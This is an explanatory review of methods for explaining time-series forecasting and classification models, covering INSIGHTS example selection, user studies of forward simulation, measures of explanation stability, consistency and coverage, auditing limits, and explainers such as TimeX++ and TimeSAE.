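### How INSIGHTS chooses windows

Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, choose examples for models that forecast time series. Their examples are short windows, each extending a set number of steps before and after some time *t*. The user decides what makes a window important by selecting utility functions, and the paper offers three:

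- Trend: *W*ₕ max(*Y*, 0)² + *W*ₗ max(−*Y*, 0)², where *Y* is the slope over the window and the two weights say how much rises and falls matter.
- Leaving the normal range: the sum of two S-shaped curves, one for each limit of the range. The score rises as the reading at *t* crosses a limit and then levels off, so very extreme values gain little more.
- Sudden change: (*Y*′ − *Y*)², where *Y*′ is the slope over the steps leading up to *t*.

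If a patient's blood pressure readings are 70, 70, 70, 70, 64, 58 and 52, and *t* is the fourth reading, the slope over the window is −3 per step and the slope leading up to *t* is 0. If falls have a weight of 2, the trend score is 2 × 9 = 18 and the sudden-change score is 9. A pressure that fell by 3 at every step would have the same trend score but a sudden-change score of 0. If the lower limit of the normal range is 65, the range score is low at *t*, where the reading is 70, and high three steps later.

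INSIGHTS ranks all the windows separately by each utility and alternates between the rankings. It starts with the highest-scoring window, after adjusting for the spread of each utility. On each later turn, it takes several top candidates that do not overlap the windows already chosen and measures how different each is from those windows. It keeps the candidate with the largest distance to its most similar chosen window. For example, a candidate at distances 8 and 1 from two chosen windows loses to one at distances 4 and 3, because the first nearly duplicates a chosen window.

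The distance measure is dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the time axis to line up two series before comparing them. The series 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 differ by 10 in total when compared step by step, but their warped distance is zero. A step-by-step comparison could fill a summary with the same surge at slightly different times. The user can also ask for some windows of median importance, which show how the model behaves when nothing remarkable happens.

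### Events in the signal

In the first evaluation, Eini Porat and colleagues tested whether the chosen windows contain important events of different kinds. They used 1,000 synthetic seasonal series of 500 steps each, with four types of labelled event: slowly evolving events, two kinds of sudden surge, and out-of-bounds values. The table shows the share of event types that appeared in summaries of different sizes.

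| Method | 6 examples | 8 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHTS | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ProtoDash | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| MMD-critic | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 25% |

INSIGHTS found one more event type than ProtoDash, and every window ProtoDash chose also contained an event. A version of INSIGHTS without time warping found only three of the four types until the summary had 20 examples, which suggests that the warping helps. But both the series and the original utility scores come from an earlier paper by Eini-Porat, and the three utilities correspond closely to the labelled events, so the test shows that INSIGHTS finds what its user has told it to look for.

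The second dataset contained 120 overnight recordings of brain activity during sleep. INSIGHTS covered 80 per cent of the event types, and every window it chose contained an event, while random choice scored zero on both measures. ProtoDash and MMD-critic ran out of resources on a server with 500 gigabytes of memory, even with only 30 per cent of the recordings. The speed advantage is convincing, since the running time of INSIGHTS grows only slightly faster than the size of the data. The 80 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because the paper lists four event types and a single summary could cover 75 or 100 per cent of them but not 80. The utilities for this dataset also used standard event-detection features, and the labels came from standard signal processing, so the features and labels may overlap.

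Neither dataset involved a forecasting model. The results describe how well INSIGHTS summarises signals, and say nothing about whether the summaries explain a model.

### Clinicians and stock charts

Eini Porat and colleagues then interviewed three intensive-care clinicians about a model that forecasts heart rate. Each clinician saw three summaries of the model in random order, one made by INSIGHTS, one by ProtoDash and one by random choice. With the INSIGHTS summary, clinicians commented on how the model handled oscillations, trends and sudden events. With ProtoDash, they commented mainly on the model's caution and its handling of trends, and they rarely commented on the model's behaviour with the random summary. Clinicians who began with one of the other summaries noticed more when they reached INSIGHTS, but anyone who saw INSIGHTS first had nothing to add after seeing the others.

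One clinician suspected that the model relied too much on the latest three readings, which matched a setting in the model. The paper does not report checking the other comments against the model, so they could be mistaken. The clinicians called the model "good" whichever summary they saw, and still wanted a heatmap or something similar to understand individual forecasts.

The third evaluation tested understanding more directly. The model forecast the share prices of Microsoft, Amazon and General Electric by repeating the previous price with some noise added. Participants studied six examples, then answered four questions. Each question showed a new price chart with three possible forecasts, and participants had to pick the one from the model they had seen. The 49 people with an INSIGHTS summary were right 77 per cent of the time, and the 54 with a ProtoDash summary were right 68 per cent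 of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant at the usual level (*p* = 0.08), so the abstract's claim of enhanced understanding is too strong if it means an improvement over ProtoDash. The INSIGHTS group also rated its explanations as more complete and the task as less demanding.

Both groups learned something, but no group saw random examples or no examples, so we can't tell how much the careful selection contributed. The task also suits INSIGHTS, because a model that repeats the previous price lags one step behind, which is easy to see during a sharp rise or fall and almost invisible when the price is steady. The model follows this rule everywhere, so the study could not show whether readers would notice when a model behaves differently in different situations.

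### The windows do not depend on the model

The published INSIGHTS algorithm takes the data, the utility functions and the number of examples as input, but not the model or its forecasts. It would therefore choose the same windows for two forecasting models applied to the same data, and only the forecasts drawn in them would differ. Eini Porat and colleagues contrast INSIGHTS with prototype methods because it summarises "model-relevant temporal behaviors", but relevance here means what the user considers important in the signal. They also suggest using INSIGHTS to search large collections of series without any model, and two clinicians proposed using it to brief the next shift on their patients.

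This independence can hide a serious fault from a clinician who studies the whole summary. Suppose a heart-rate forecaster works well except that it forecasts 120 when a sensor comes loose and the recording stays flat at 80. A flat window has no trend, no sudden change and a normal value, so it has the lowest possible score for the first two utilities and a very low one for the third. INSIGHTS would not choose it as an important window, and would choose it as a median example only if about half of all the windows scored equally low.

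Eini Porat and colleagues left the forecasts out of the utility scores so that a summary would also show the model's successes, because the earlier scores evaluated forecasting errors. A user could make the selection depend partly on the forecasts again by adding a utility for the squared forecasting error, which would be 40² = 1,600 in the flat window. INSIGHTS takes turns between utilities, so the summary would still include windows chosen for other reasons. An error-based utility would miss cases in which the model is right for the wrong reason. To find those, the selection would need to use attributions, as submodular pick does, and the attributions may be incorrect.

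The summary also doesn't show how often each pattern occurs. Sharp drops may be rare even if five of the six windows contain one, and a reader can't tell whether the forecaster's behaviour on one drop is typical of its behaviour on similar drops. ProtoDash's weights give some indication of frequency, but they reflect how many inputs are similar, not whether the model behaves similarly on them.

### Can people predict the model?

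The stock-price study resembles forward simulation, a test in which people predict a model's output for inputs they haven't seen. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) showed each participant 16 examples with the model's predictions, then asked them to predict its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Participants then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the test on the same new inputs. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, though a second look at the examples could also help. In a second test, participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input.

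*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports that people reached 81.9 per cent accuracy with LIME and 75.8 per cent with Anchors, a method that explains predictions with rules, though the margins of error, nearly nine points each, overlap. A program trained on only 16 examples of the same task reached 94.2 per cent with LIME and 89.2 per cent with Anchors. The explanations therefore contained more usable information than people extracted from them. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), which used the same design, found that participants' accuracy hardly changed after they saw the explanations.

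Few such studies use time series. Forecasts are awkward to use in them because the answer is a number. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* rejected forward simulation for this reason and instead asked people whether they agreed with the model's forecast, which measures acceptance more than understanding. The stock-price study avoided the problem of numerical answers by offering a choice of three forecasts.

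For classification, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with 200 people. Each series was a 200-step random walk with a 30-step peak added for one class or a 30-step valley for the other. Participants saw each series with a heatmap and predicted which class a simulated AI would assign. They practised on 20 series with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. The heatmap showed where the peak or valley was, but participants had to work out that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. For three of the four groups, the researchers moved the highlighted region so that it only partly overlapped the pattern.

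| Overlap with the pattern | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Participants who described the pattern correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People were close to guessing when the overlap was 70 per cent, a score that might look respectable in a planted-pattern test. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, but between 70 and 55 per cent the researchers could rule out a drop of ten points or more in people's performance. Improving an attribution method's score may therefore make no difference to users over part of the scale.

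Even with perfect heatmaps, the group split into people who did very well and people who stayed near chance. Of the 51 participants, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 series correctly. Only 12 of those 23 described the right pattern, while 9 described a wrong one and 2 described none. Some may have understood the rule without being able to describe it. The random walk can also mask a peak or valley, so a perfect score may have been impossible. Without a group that saw no heatmap, we can't tell whether the poor heatmaps were useless or misleading.

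Baer and colleagues used an artificial rule instead of a trained model so they could control exactly how correct each heatmap was. Real models usually follow more complicated rules, and participants had no expertise to draw on. A cardiologist reading ECGs might do better, or might see a familiar medical pattern that the model does not use.

### Overrated understanding

People's own reports of whether they understand a model are unreliable, although they are much easier to collect than test results. In the group with 70 per cent overlap, 40 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37 per cent in the group with 55 per cent overlap, even though their predictions were barely better than chance. Ratings were related to accuracy only in the group with perfect heatmaps, and the relationship there was moderate.

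*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) studied how people generalise from local explanations. The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees that predicted the risk of default on a loan from seven facts about the applicant. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, with each fact coloured by its SHAP value, and could load more requests or try invented ones. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online. At several stages, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the facts and 7 meant also knowing how they interact.

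| Rating after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants answered eight questions about what the model would predict. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing the explanations and exploring freely, people therefore did better than chance by only about one answer. Writing an explanation lowered the moderated group's self-ratings but had little effect on the online group, who spent less time on it. Most online participants lowered their self-ratings only when they saw their results.

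Chromik and colleagues conclude that people overestimate what they learn from such explanations. The ratings support this but do not show that the explanations caused most of the overconfidence. Online participants already rated themselves at 4.33 before seeing any explanations, and the explanations added only 0.42. A comparison group that took the same test without explanations would have shown whether confidence falls just as far without them.

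Six participants who thought aloud gave some idea of what went wrong. One decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of other features, then loaded more requests and found an exception. Some did not know when an unusual case should change their general rule. Others assumed that a feature such as the number of dependants must always push the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it did not. Chromik and colleagues chose tabular data partly because each named column keeps the same meaning in every row, so generalising from a handful of time series is probably harder.

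The same study suggests a practical way to use examples. Most participants, 85 per cent with a moderator and 69 per cent online, said the procedure helped them judge their own understanding. A hospital could show clinicians heart-rate windows with the model's forecasts, then give them new windows, ask them to pick the model's forecast from three options for each, and reveal the answer. The new windows should include quiet and faulty recordings as well as dramatic events, because a clinician who has seen only dramatic events has no basis for predicting what the model does the rest of the time.

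## Whether explanations hold for other inputs

People who study explanations for a few time series then apply what they have learned to new ones. Even with the same model and data source, saying that an explanation generalises can mean three things: similar inputs get similar explanations (stability), inputs with the same explanation get the same output (consistency), or a claim drawn from one input is true of many others (reach). A method can have any one of these properties without the others.

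### Stability, consistency and reach

To measure stability, we have to choose a distance between inputs and a distance between explanations. For example, we could add a little noise to a heart trace, compute the heatmap again and take the rank correlation between the two heatmaps.

A constant explanation, such as "the model read the whole trace", is perfectly stable but uninformative. An explanation can also be unstable because it correctly describes the model. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two readings. At (1.01, 1) the gradient is (1, 0), and at (1, 1.01) it is (0, 1). The inputs are almost identical and the output is 1.01 both times, but all the importance moves from one reading to the other. Both gradients are correct, because the model switches between the readings. A method that smoothed over the switch would be more stable but less faithful.

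Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define consistency for classifiers. If *e*(*x*) is the explanation of input *x*, its consistency is

*m*ᶜ(*x*) = Pr[*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*)]

where *x*′ is a random input from the data the system meets in practice. If "a deep dip after the main spike" explains both a trace classified as a heart attack and one classified as healthy, the explanation has left out something that the model used.

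Uninformative explanations can also have high consistency. If the explanation is the same for every trace, its consistency is the probability that two random traces get the same output. For a model that labels 90 per cent of traces "normal", that is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An explanation that highlights the entire input has a consistency of 1, because no two different traces share the same explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that SHAP also has perfect consistency, because its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so identical scores imply identical outputs. However, two real inputs almost never have identical scores.

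We can measure reach only if the explanation specifies where it applies. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, produces rules that do this. Each rule is a list of conditions on the input, such as "the reading at step 42 is at most 0.58", under which the model almost always gives the same output. If *R* is the set of inputs that meet the conditions, then

coverage = Pr[*x*′ ∈ *R*]

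precision = Pr[*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *x*′ ∈ *R*]

Precision is the share of all inputs meeting a rule's conditions that get the same prediction, while consistency is that share among only the inputs for which the method gave that rule as the explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues extend precision to other kinds of explanation and call it "sufficiency". They illustrate the difference between precision and consistency with census data and a model that predicted an income of at most $50,000 for a 38-year-old man working in farming or fishing. With a low precision threshold, Anchors explained this prediction with a rule whose conditions were met by 7,438 test records. The model made the same prediction for 7,049 of them, so precision was 0.95. Anchors gave this rule as the explanation for 2,364 records, and the model made the same prediction for all of them, so consistency was 1. The 389 records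 with a different prediction all had other explanations, so they did not lower consistency.

A higher threshold produced a stricter rule with a precision of 0.98, but it applied to only 1,690 records. One of its conditions was about the record's statistical weight in the census survey, which is not a fact about the man.

Suppose the explanation of one heart trace suggests the rule "if the stretch after the main spike stays above the resting level, the model outputs 'heart attack'". We test the rule on 1,000 other traces. It applies to 200 of them, and the model outputs "heart attack" for 190 of those 200, so the rule's coverage is 0.20 and its precision is 0.95. If the model outputs "heart attack" for 300 of the 1,000 traces, the rule's precision is much higher than the 0.30 we would expect by chance, and the rule applies to 190 of those 300 traces.

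The same rule could use fixed positions instead: "if the readings from step 410 to step 440 are above the resting level". Heartbeats start at different moments in different traces, so this version might apply to only 12 traces. If the model outputs "heart attack" for all 12, the measured precision is 1, but the true precision could easily be as low as 0.8. If a rule applies to 200 traces and the model outputs "heart attack" for 190 of them, the true precision is very likely between 0.91 and 0.97.

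A heatmap has no coverage or precision until someone specifies which other inputs it should describe. A counterfactual does imply a region, because if the nearest series with a different output is at distance 5, every series closer than 5 must get the original output. There may be no other real series that close, though. For a forecasting model, measuring precision also requires a tolerance, such as counting a prediction of the model's forecast as right if it is within 20 megawatts of that forecast.

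### Heatmaps for the same readings in different positions

Many models read a long recording through a sliding window, so the same readings appear at different positions in successive inputs. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested whether the heatmaps for these inputs assign the same importance to the shared readings. They call this property consistency, which is stability in the sense used here.

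They took five single-variable datasets and embedded each series in a larger array of random noise, with four variables and about 1.7 times as many time steps. They placed the series at the beginning, middle or end of the array and trained an LSTM (a recurrent network), a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer on all the versions. They then computed attributions with feature permutation, feature ablation and integrated gradients, and compared the rankings of scores within the embedded series across the three positions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table summarises the 15 combinations of dataset and method for each network.

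| Network | Lowest τ | Median τ | Highest τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| TCN | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | −0.11 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Balestra and colleagues attribute the LSTM's high agreement to its importance scores piling up on the last time steps, wherever the series was in the noise. On the power-demand data, feature permutation had a τ of 0.94 for the LSTM, but its top-ranked scores included at most 4 per cent of the readings in the embedded series. Feature ablation on the transformer had a τ of −0.05 on the same data, yet its top-ranked scores included between 83 and 93 per cent of those readings. The unstable heatmaps were therefore much better at locating the real data.

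The low agreement for the other two networks may come from the networks rather than the attribution methods, because a network may use the same readings differently at different positions. Rankings can also exaggerate small differences. If three readings score 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 at one position and the reverse at another, τ is −1, although the two heatmaps would look the same. Balestra and colleagues also tested moving the series to a different variable, but they trained separate classifiers for the two arrangements, so the differences they found may come from the classifiers.

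### The Attribution Stability Indicator

Despite its name, the Attribution Stability Indicator (ASI) does not measure stability in this sense. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator*, alter the highest-scoring steps of a series, recompute the attribution and combine four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

ASI = ¼ [*w*₁ × (same class) + *w*₂ × (1 − output change) + *w*₃ × (attribution similarity) + *w*₄ × (1 − series similarity)]

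"Same class" is 1 if the predicted class stays the same and 0 if it changes. The output change is a distance between the old and new class probabilities, and the two similarities are correlations rescaled to between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better, so an attribution method does well if a small alteration to the series changes both the predicted class and the attribution a lot.

Suppose an alteration flips the class, with an output change of 0.6 and a series similarity of 0.95. If all the weights are 1 and the attribution similarity is 0.4, the ASI is (0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.05)/4 = 0.21. If the attribution had stayed exactly the same, the ASI would be 0.36, which is worse. One reason to reward change here is that a new prediction may depend on different parts of the series. But we also want to know whether the attribution stays the same when the prediction does, and the ASI penalises methods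 whose attributions stay the same.

The user chooses the weights. Schlegel and Keim mostly used 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 3 in their experiments on FordA, FordB and ElectricDevices, which gave the similarity of the series six times the weight of the similarity of the attributions. The ASI distinguished between methods that had flipped almost the same number of predictions. It was less successful at another of their aims, identifying attributions that form a separate cluster for each class. With a ResNet on FordB, for example, the SHAP-based methods formed clearer clusters than the gradient methods but had worse ASI scores. For ElectricDevices, Schlegel and Keim suggest different weights that make the score agree with the clusters, so the choice of weights depends partly on the result the user hopes to see.

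### Turning attributions into rules

In *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) convert heatmaps into rules that can be tested on other series. They start with the LIME or SHAP scores for one series and keep only the time steps whose scores exceed a threshold. They vary the readings at those steps together, find an interval for each reading within which the model's prediction stays the same, and join the intervals with "and". They then use test series to measure the rule's coverage and its confidence, or precision, which is the share of covered series for which the model predicts the same class. The test series are real, but the intervals come from altered series that may be off-distribution.

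For one heartbeat in ECG200, the Anchors rule had two conditions: the reading at step 42 is at most 0.58, and the reading at step 51 is at most 0.23. Its coverage was 0.20 and its confidence was 0.90. The rule built from SHAP scores had 14 intervals, and the one built from LIME scores had 36. Both had a coverage of 0.02 and a confidence of 1.00.

Those perfect scores are very weak evidence that the rules generalise. ECG200 contains 200 heartbeats, and Mozolewski and colleagues held out a quarter of them for testing, so a coverage of 0.02 is one heartbeat out of 50. That heartbeat is presumably the one being explained, which meets the rule and has the predicted class by construction. The Anchors rule covered 10 heartbeats and was right on 9. If we exclude the explained heartbeat, it was right on 8 of 9, which is much better evidence of generalisation.

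PHAR can also combine rules from several methods. Its "best" option picks the rule with the highest confidence, which for this heartbeat was the LIME rule with 36 intervals. Selecting by confidence alone favours rules that apply to almost no other inputs. Over 27 datasets, this option raised median confidence from 0.85 to 0.97 but lowered median coverage from 0.17 to 0.11.

The next table shows medians over the ten datasets on which Mozolewski and colleagues ran all three methods.

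| Source of the rule | Confidence | Coverage | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.88 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| LIME | 0.88 | 0.12 | 13.5 |
| SHAP | 0.94 | 0.09 | 7.1 |

Rules with more conditions tended to cover fewer series, but with only ten datasets, the differences in coverage and confidence between Anchors and both LIME and SHAP were not statistically significant. The figures for LIME and SHAP are probably also too high, because Mozolewski and colleagues chose PHAR's settings to maximise coverage times confidence on the test set. A fair test would need a third set of series that was not used to choose the settings. They also did not examine the rules' stability, meaning whether similar series get similar rules.

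### Rules that almost never apply

We can only check an explanation on other inputs if we have some to which it applies. Dasgupta and colleagues show that this quickly becomes difficult as the number of possible explanations grows. They used decision trees as both the model and the explanation, so the true consistency and precision were exactly 1. A small sample gave an accurate estimate when there were 64 possible explanations, but with 2,048 they needed 4,300 records before the estimate reached even 0.9, because their estimator counts an explanation that appears only once as a failure.

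SHAP scores on the census data had the same problem. Hardly any two records had the same scores, so the estimated consistency was 0.02, although the true value is 1. Rounding the scores raised the estimate to as much as 0.95. On a chess dataset, rounding did not help, and keeping only the sign of each score raised the estimate to 0.33. The rounded scores are also a different explanation from the original ones and no longer guarantee perfect consistency.

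If no explanation ever repeats, the problem cannot be solved statistically. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explanation methods can give identical results on every finite sample even though one has consistency and precision of 1 and the other has 0.5.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) extends this to explanations that cover a region of continuous inputs. It describes a local explanation as a region *R*ₓ around the input and a simple classifier *g*ₓ meant to imitate the model there. For Anchors, *g*ₓ always outputs the same class. For gradients and LIME, it is roughly a linear classifier in a small neighbourhood. The local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which *g*ₓ and the model disagree, so for Anchors it equals one minus the precision. The local mass, which is the same as coverage, is the probability that a random input falls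 in the region.

In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's framework, an auditor does not trust the company that provides the explanations. The auditor sees a random sample of inputs with the model's outputs and explanations, but cannot look inside the model or submit further inputs. From this sample, the auditor estimates how many explanations have a local loss above a chosen limit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs more data when the regions the explanations cover are smaller, and that auditing is feasible when these regions are reasonably large.

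If an explanation is valid only in a region with a probability of one in a million, the auditor needs about a million samples to expect one test case, and even then has a 37 per cent chance of finding none. Collecting 200 cases, as in the heart-trace example, would take about 200 million samples. Regions can easily be this small. If a rule has 20 independent conditions and half of all series meet each one, the probability of meeting all 20 is ½²⁰, or about one in a million.

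Unlike this auditor, a hospital that owns its classifier can submit any series it likes. It could generate test cases inside the region by slightly altering a real trace, but it would have to show that the altered traces are realistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest giving an official auditor more access to the model. They also note that passing the audit would not be enough to establish trust, since an explanation can match the model closely throughout its region and still mislead in other ways. Their framework does not cover SHAP, because it is unclear which region or simple classifier a set of Shapley values corresponds to.

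### What an explanation rules out

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation tells us about a model beyond its output for the one input. Suppose we know only that the model belongs to some broad class of functions. Its output for *x* rules out every function that would have given a different output, and the explanation rules out every remaining function that would have produced a different explanation. The researchers call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of functions than the output alone did.

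Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random labels on a sample of inputs. An explanation may therefore rule out many functions and still be uninformative, if the remaining functions can fit any labels on the sample.

The toy model *f*(*x*) = *x*₁*x*₂ outputs 6 at (2, 3), where its slope with respect to the first reading is 3. If we know only that the model is differentiable, we can't infer anything from this slope about the output when the first reading is 2.1, because the function could bend sharply in between. If we also know that the slope changes by at most 10 per unit, the output at 2.1 must lie between 6.25 and 6.35. To use the gradient at other inputs, we therefore need information about the model from another source.

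Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for several methods in a setting of tabular data:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions in general | Functions with low gradients and curvature |
| Counterfactual | Differentiable functions in general | Functions whose output changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees in general | Decision trees of small depth |
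| Anchors | Decision trees in general | Decision trees of small depth |

The result for SHAP is less surprising given that Shapley values depend on averages. A sufficiently deep tree can change its output in tiny regions around any finite set of inputs and offset the changes elsewhere, keeping the averages the same. Günther and colleagues conclude that a user can deduce nothing tangible from current local explanations without a guarantee that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable. They propose that a provider either disclose how smooth or simple the model is, or guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

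This conclusion is too strong for a rule with measured coverage and precision. If a rule is right about the model on 190 of 200 randomly chosen traces to which it applies, we can expect it to be right on about 95 per cent of further such traces from the same source. This follows from random sampling, however complicated the model is. The complexity measure does not capture this because it allows the function to be chosen after the sample, so all the exceptions to the rule can fall on exactly the sampled inputs. The theorem does apply to someone who has a single explanation and has not tested it on any other input, as is usual for a patient or a loan applicant.

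Training also doesn't pick functions arbitrarily from such broad classes. It may favour smoother ones, but a user who relies on this is assuming something about the network that needs its own evidence.

### Claims about segments and events

These limits are less severe for explanations that cover larger regions, and a rule for time series can cover a larger region if it doesn't specify the time step. Suppose we test the pulse detector on 600 series with a pulse, 100 at each of the six steps, and 400 series of zeros. The rules "the reading at step 4 is at least 0.5" and "some reading is at least 0.5" both have a precision of 1, but the first has a coverage of 0.10 and the second 0.60. An explanation of a single series with a pulse at step 4 is compatible with both rules, and only tests on other series can show that the broader one is true.

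Autocorrelation also makes some regions larger than you would expect from the number of conditions. If the 20 conditions in the earlier example fall into four smooth stretches, and a series that meets one condition in a stretch almost always meets the rest, the region's probability is closer to ½⁴, or 1 in 16. A rule that describes each stretch, such as by its average, would cover a similar region and be much easier to read.

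The coverage and precision of an event-level rule depend on how its events are defined. If "a raised stretch after the main spike" means any average above the resting level, the rule may cover 400 of 1,000 heart traces with a precision of 0.70, while a stricter definition may cover 200 with a precision of 0.95. An analyst who tries many definitions and reports the best one will overstate its precision unless they measure it on new traces. The software also has to find the main spike correctly in every trace, or some of the apparent exceptions to the rule will be detection errors.

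The evidence that rules about events, rather than fixed time steps, work on real models is still indirect. STELLE's temporal-logic formulas can refer to events "at some point" in an interval, but Ferfoglia and colleagues tested them against the true classes, not the model's outputs. The PHAR paper measures how well its rules agree with the model, but those rules refer to fixed time steps. A direct comparison would state the same explanation once with fixed time steps and once with events, then measure the coverage and precision of both versions against the same model on the same unseen series.

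## Whether explanations hold in other contexts

A rule that predicts a classifier's output for 95 per cent of one hospital's heart traces may do worse at a second hospital, a year later, or after engineers retrain the classifier. One possible reason is that the explainer (the software that produces the explanations) is inaccurate on the new data. The other is that the explainer works well but the classifier responds to different parts of the new series, so an explanation that was correct before no longer applies.

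Comparing old and new heatmaps cannot show whether the model's behaviour has changed or whether the explainer is still right. Suppose the explainer highlights the stretch after the main spike at both the first and second hospitals. At the second, overwriting that stretch now barely changes the model's output, while overwriting the stretch before the spike changes it a lot. The heatmaps agree, but the explainer is wrong about the new traces. If the explainer had instead switched to the stretch before the spike, and overwriting had confirmed that this stretch mattered, the explainer would be right and the model's behaviour would have changed.

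### Explainers that learn from data

Integrated gradients computes each attribution directly from the model and uses no earlier data except for the baseline. Other explainers are networks trained on many series to produce a heatmap in a single pass. They are fast, but they may not work well on series from another source, even if the model they explain stays the same.

*Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) introduces TimeX, which selects the readings to keep and replaces the rest with random values with the usual mean and variance for their position. The classifier was not trained on such series, so TimeX trains a copy of it to give the same outputs for the masked series as the original gives for the full ones. TimeX also learns landmarks, which Queen and colleagues use to group explanations into recurring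 temporal patterns.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TimeX++*, object that this requires access to the classifier's weights, and that the copy can learn to classify from the mask instead of the series. For example, the explainer might keep one early reading for every heart attack and one late reading for every healthy trace. The copy could then infer the class from the reading's position. Its predictions would match the original's perfectly, even though the heatmap showed nothing the original used.

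TimeX++ therefore queries the original classifier and trains a second network, the conditioner, to turn the mask and the full series into a new, realistic series. The training loss is

*L* = *L*(output) + α*L*(mask) + β[*L*(realism) + *L*(reference)]

The output term measures how far the classifier's output for the new series differs from its output for the original. The mask term discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring steps and pulls each reading's probability of selection towards ½. The probability therefore moves far from ½ only where that is needed to match the original output. The realism term compares the distribution of new series with that of real ones, and the reference term keeps each new series close to the version padded with random values.

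The conditioner receives the full series, including the readings that the mask excludes, so it could copy evidence for the class from them into the new series. This would explain why removing the reference term, which limits what the conditioner can copy, lowered TimeX++'s score on an ECG dataset. With the main spike of each beat as the answer key, its area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) fell from 0.660 to 0.152. TimeX scored 0.472 and integrated gradients scored 0.418.

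Liu and colleagues trained and tested on different parts of the same datasets. They call their generated series "in-distributed", meaning that the series resemble the training data. TimeX++ therefore addresses the unnatural inputs that masking creates, which is a different problem from moving to data from another hospital. The evidence that the generated series are realistic is mixed. On one artificial dataset, they were closer to real data than series padded with random values when measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.060 against 0.498), but further from it when measured by maximum mean discrepancy (0.078 against 0.009).

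### Concepts that should survive a change of data

In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) try to make explanations hold on data from another source. They use a sparse autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder *E* describes each series with a few active "concepts" from a large dictionary, and a decoder *g* rebuilds the series from them. A concept is active only if its value exceeds a learned threshold. One of their energy datasets has 7 variables and 96 steps, or 672 readings, and its dictionary has about 1,140 concepts.

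Researchers who study language models usually train sparse autoencoders on a model's internal activations. TimeSAE instead takes the series itself as input and needs only the model's outputs. The loss is

*L* = ‖*x* − *g*(*E*(*x*))‖² + η × (number of active concepts) + ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*g*(*E*(*x*)))‖² + α*L*(consistency) + λ*L*(counterfactual)

The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction from few concepts. The third requires the model to give the rebuilt series the same output as the original. Any sufficiently accurate reconstruction meets this requirement, whichever concepts the model uses, so meeting it is weak evidence on its own that the concepts explain the output.

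The consistency term prepares the encoder for new combinations of concepts. It takes a combination *c*′ that may never occur in the training data, decodes it into a series, encodes that series again and penalises the difference:

*L*(consistency) = average of ‖*E*(*g*(*c*′)) − *c*′‖²

Suppose "evening peak" and "cold-spell rise" never occur together in training. TimeSAE combines them with values of 0.8 and 0.5. If the encoder then recovers 0.8 and 0.1 from the decoded series, the loss is 0.4² = 0.16. Training reduces this loss, so the encoder should detect both concepts when a cold evening occurs. The loss cannot help with a shape that no combination of concepts can produce, such as a midday dip in a region where factories close for lunch. It also does not include the model *f*, so the encoder could identify both concepts correctly while the model responded unexpectedly to the combination.

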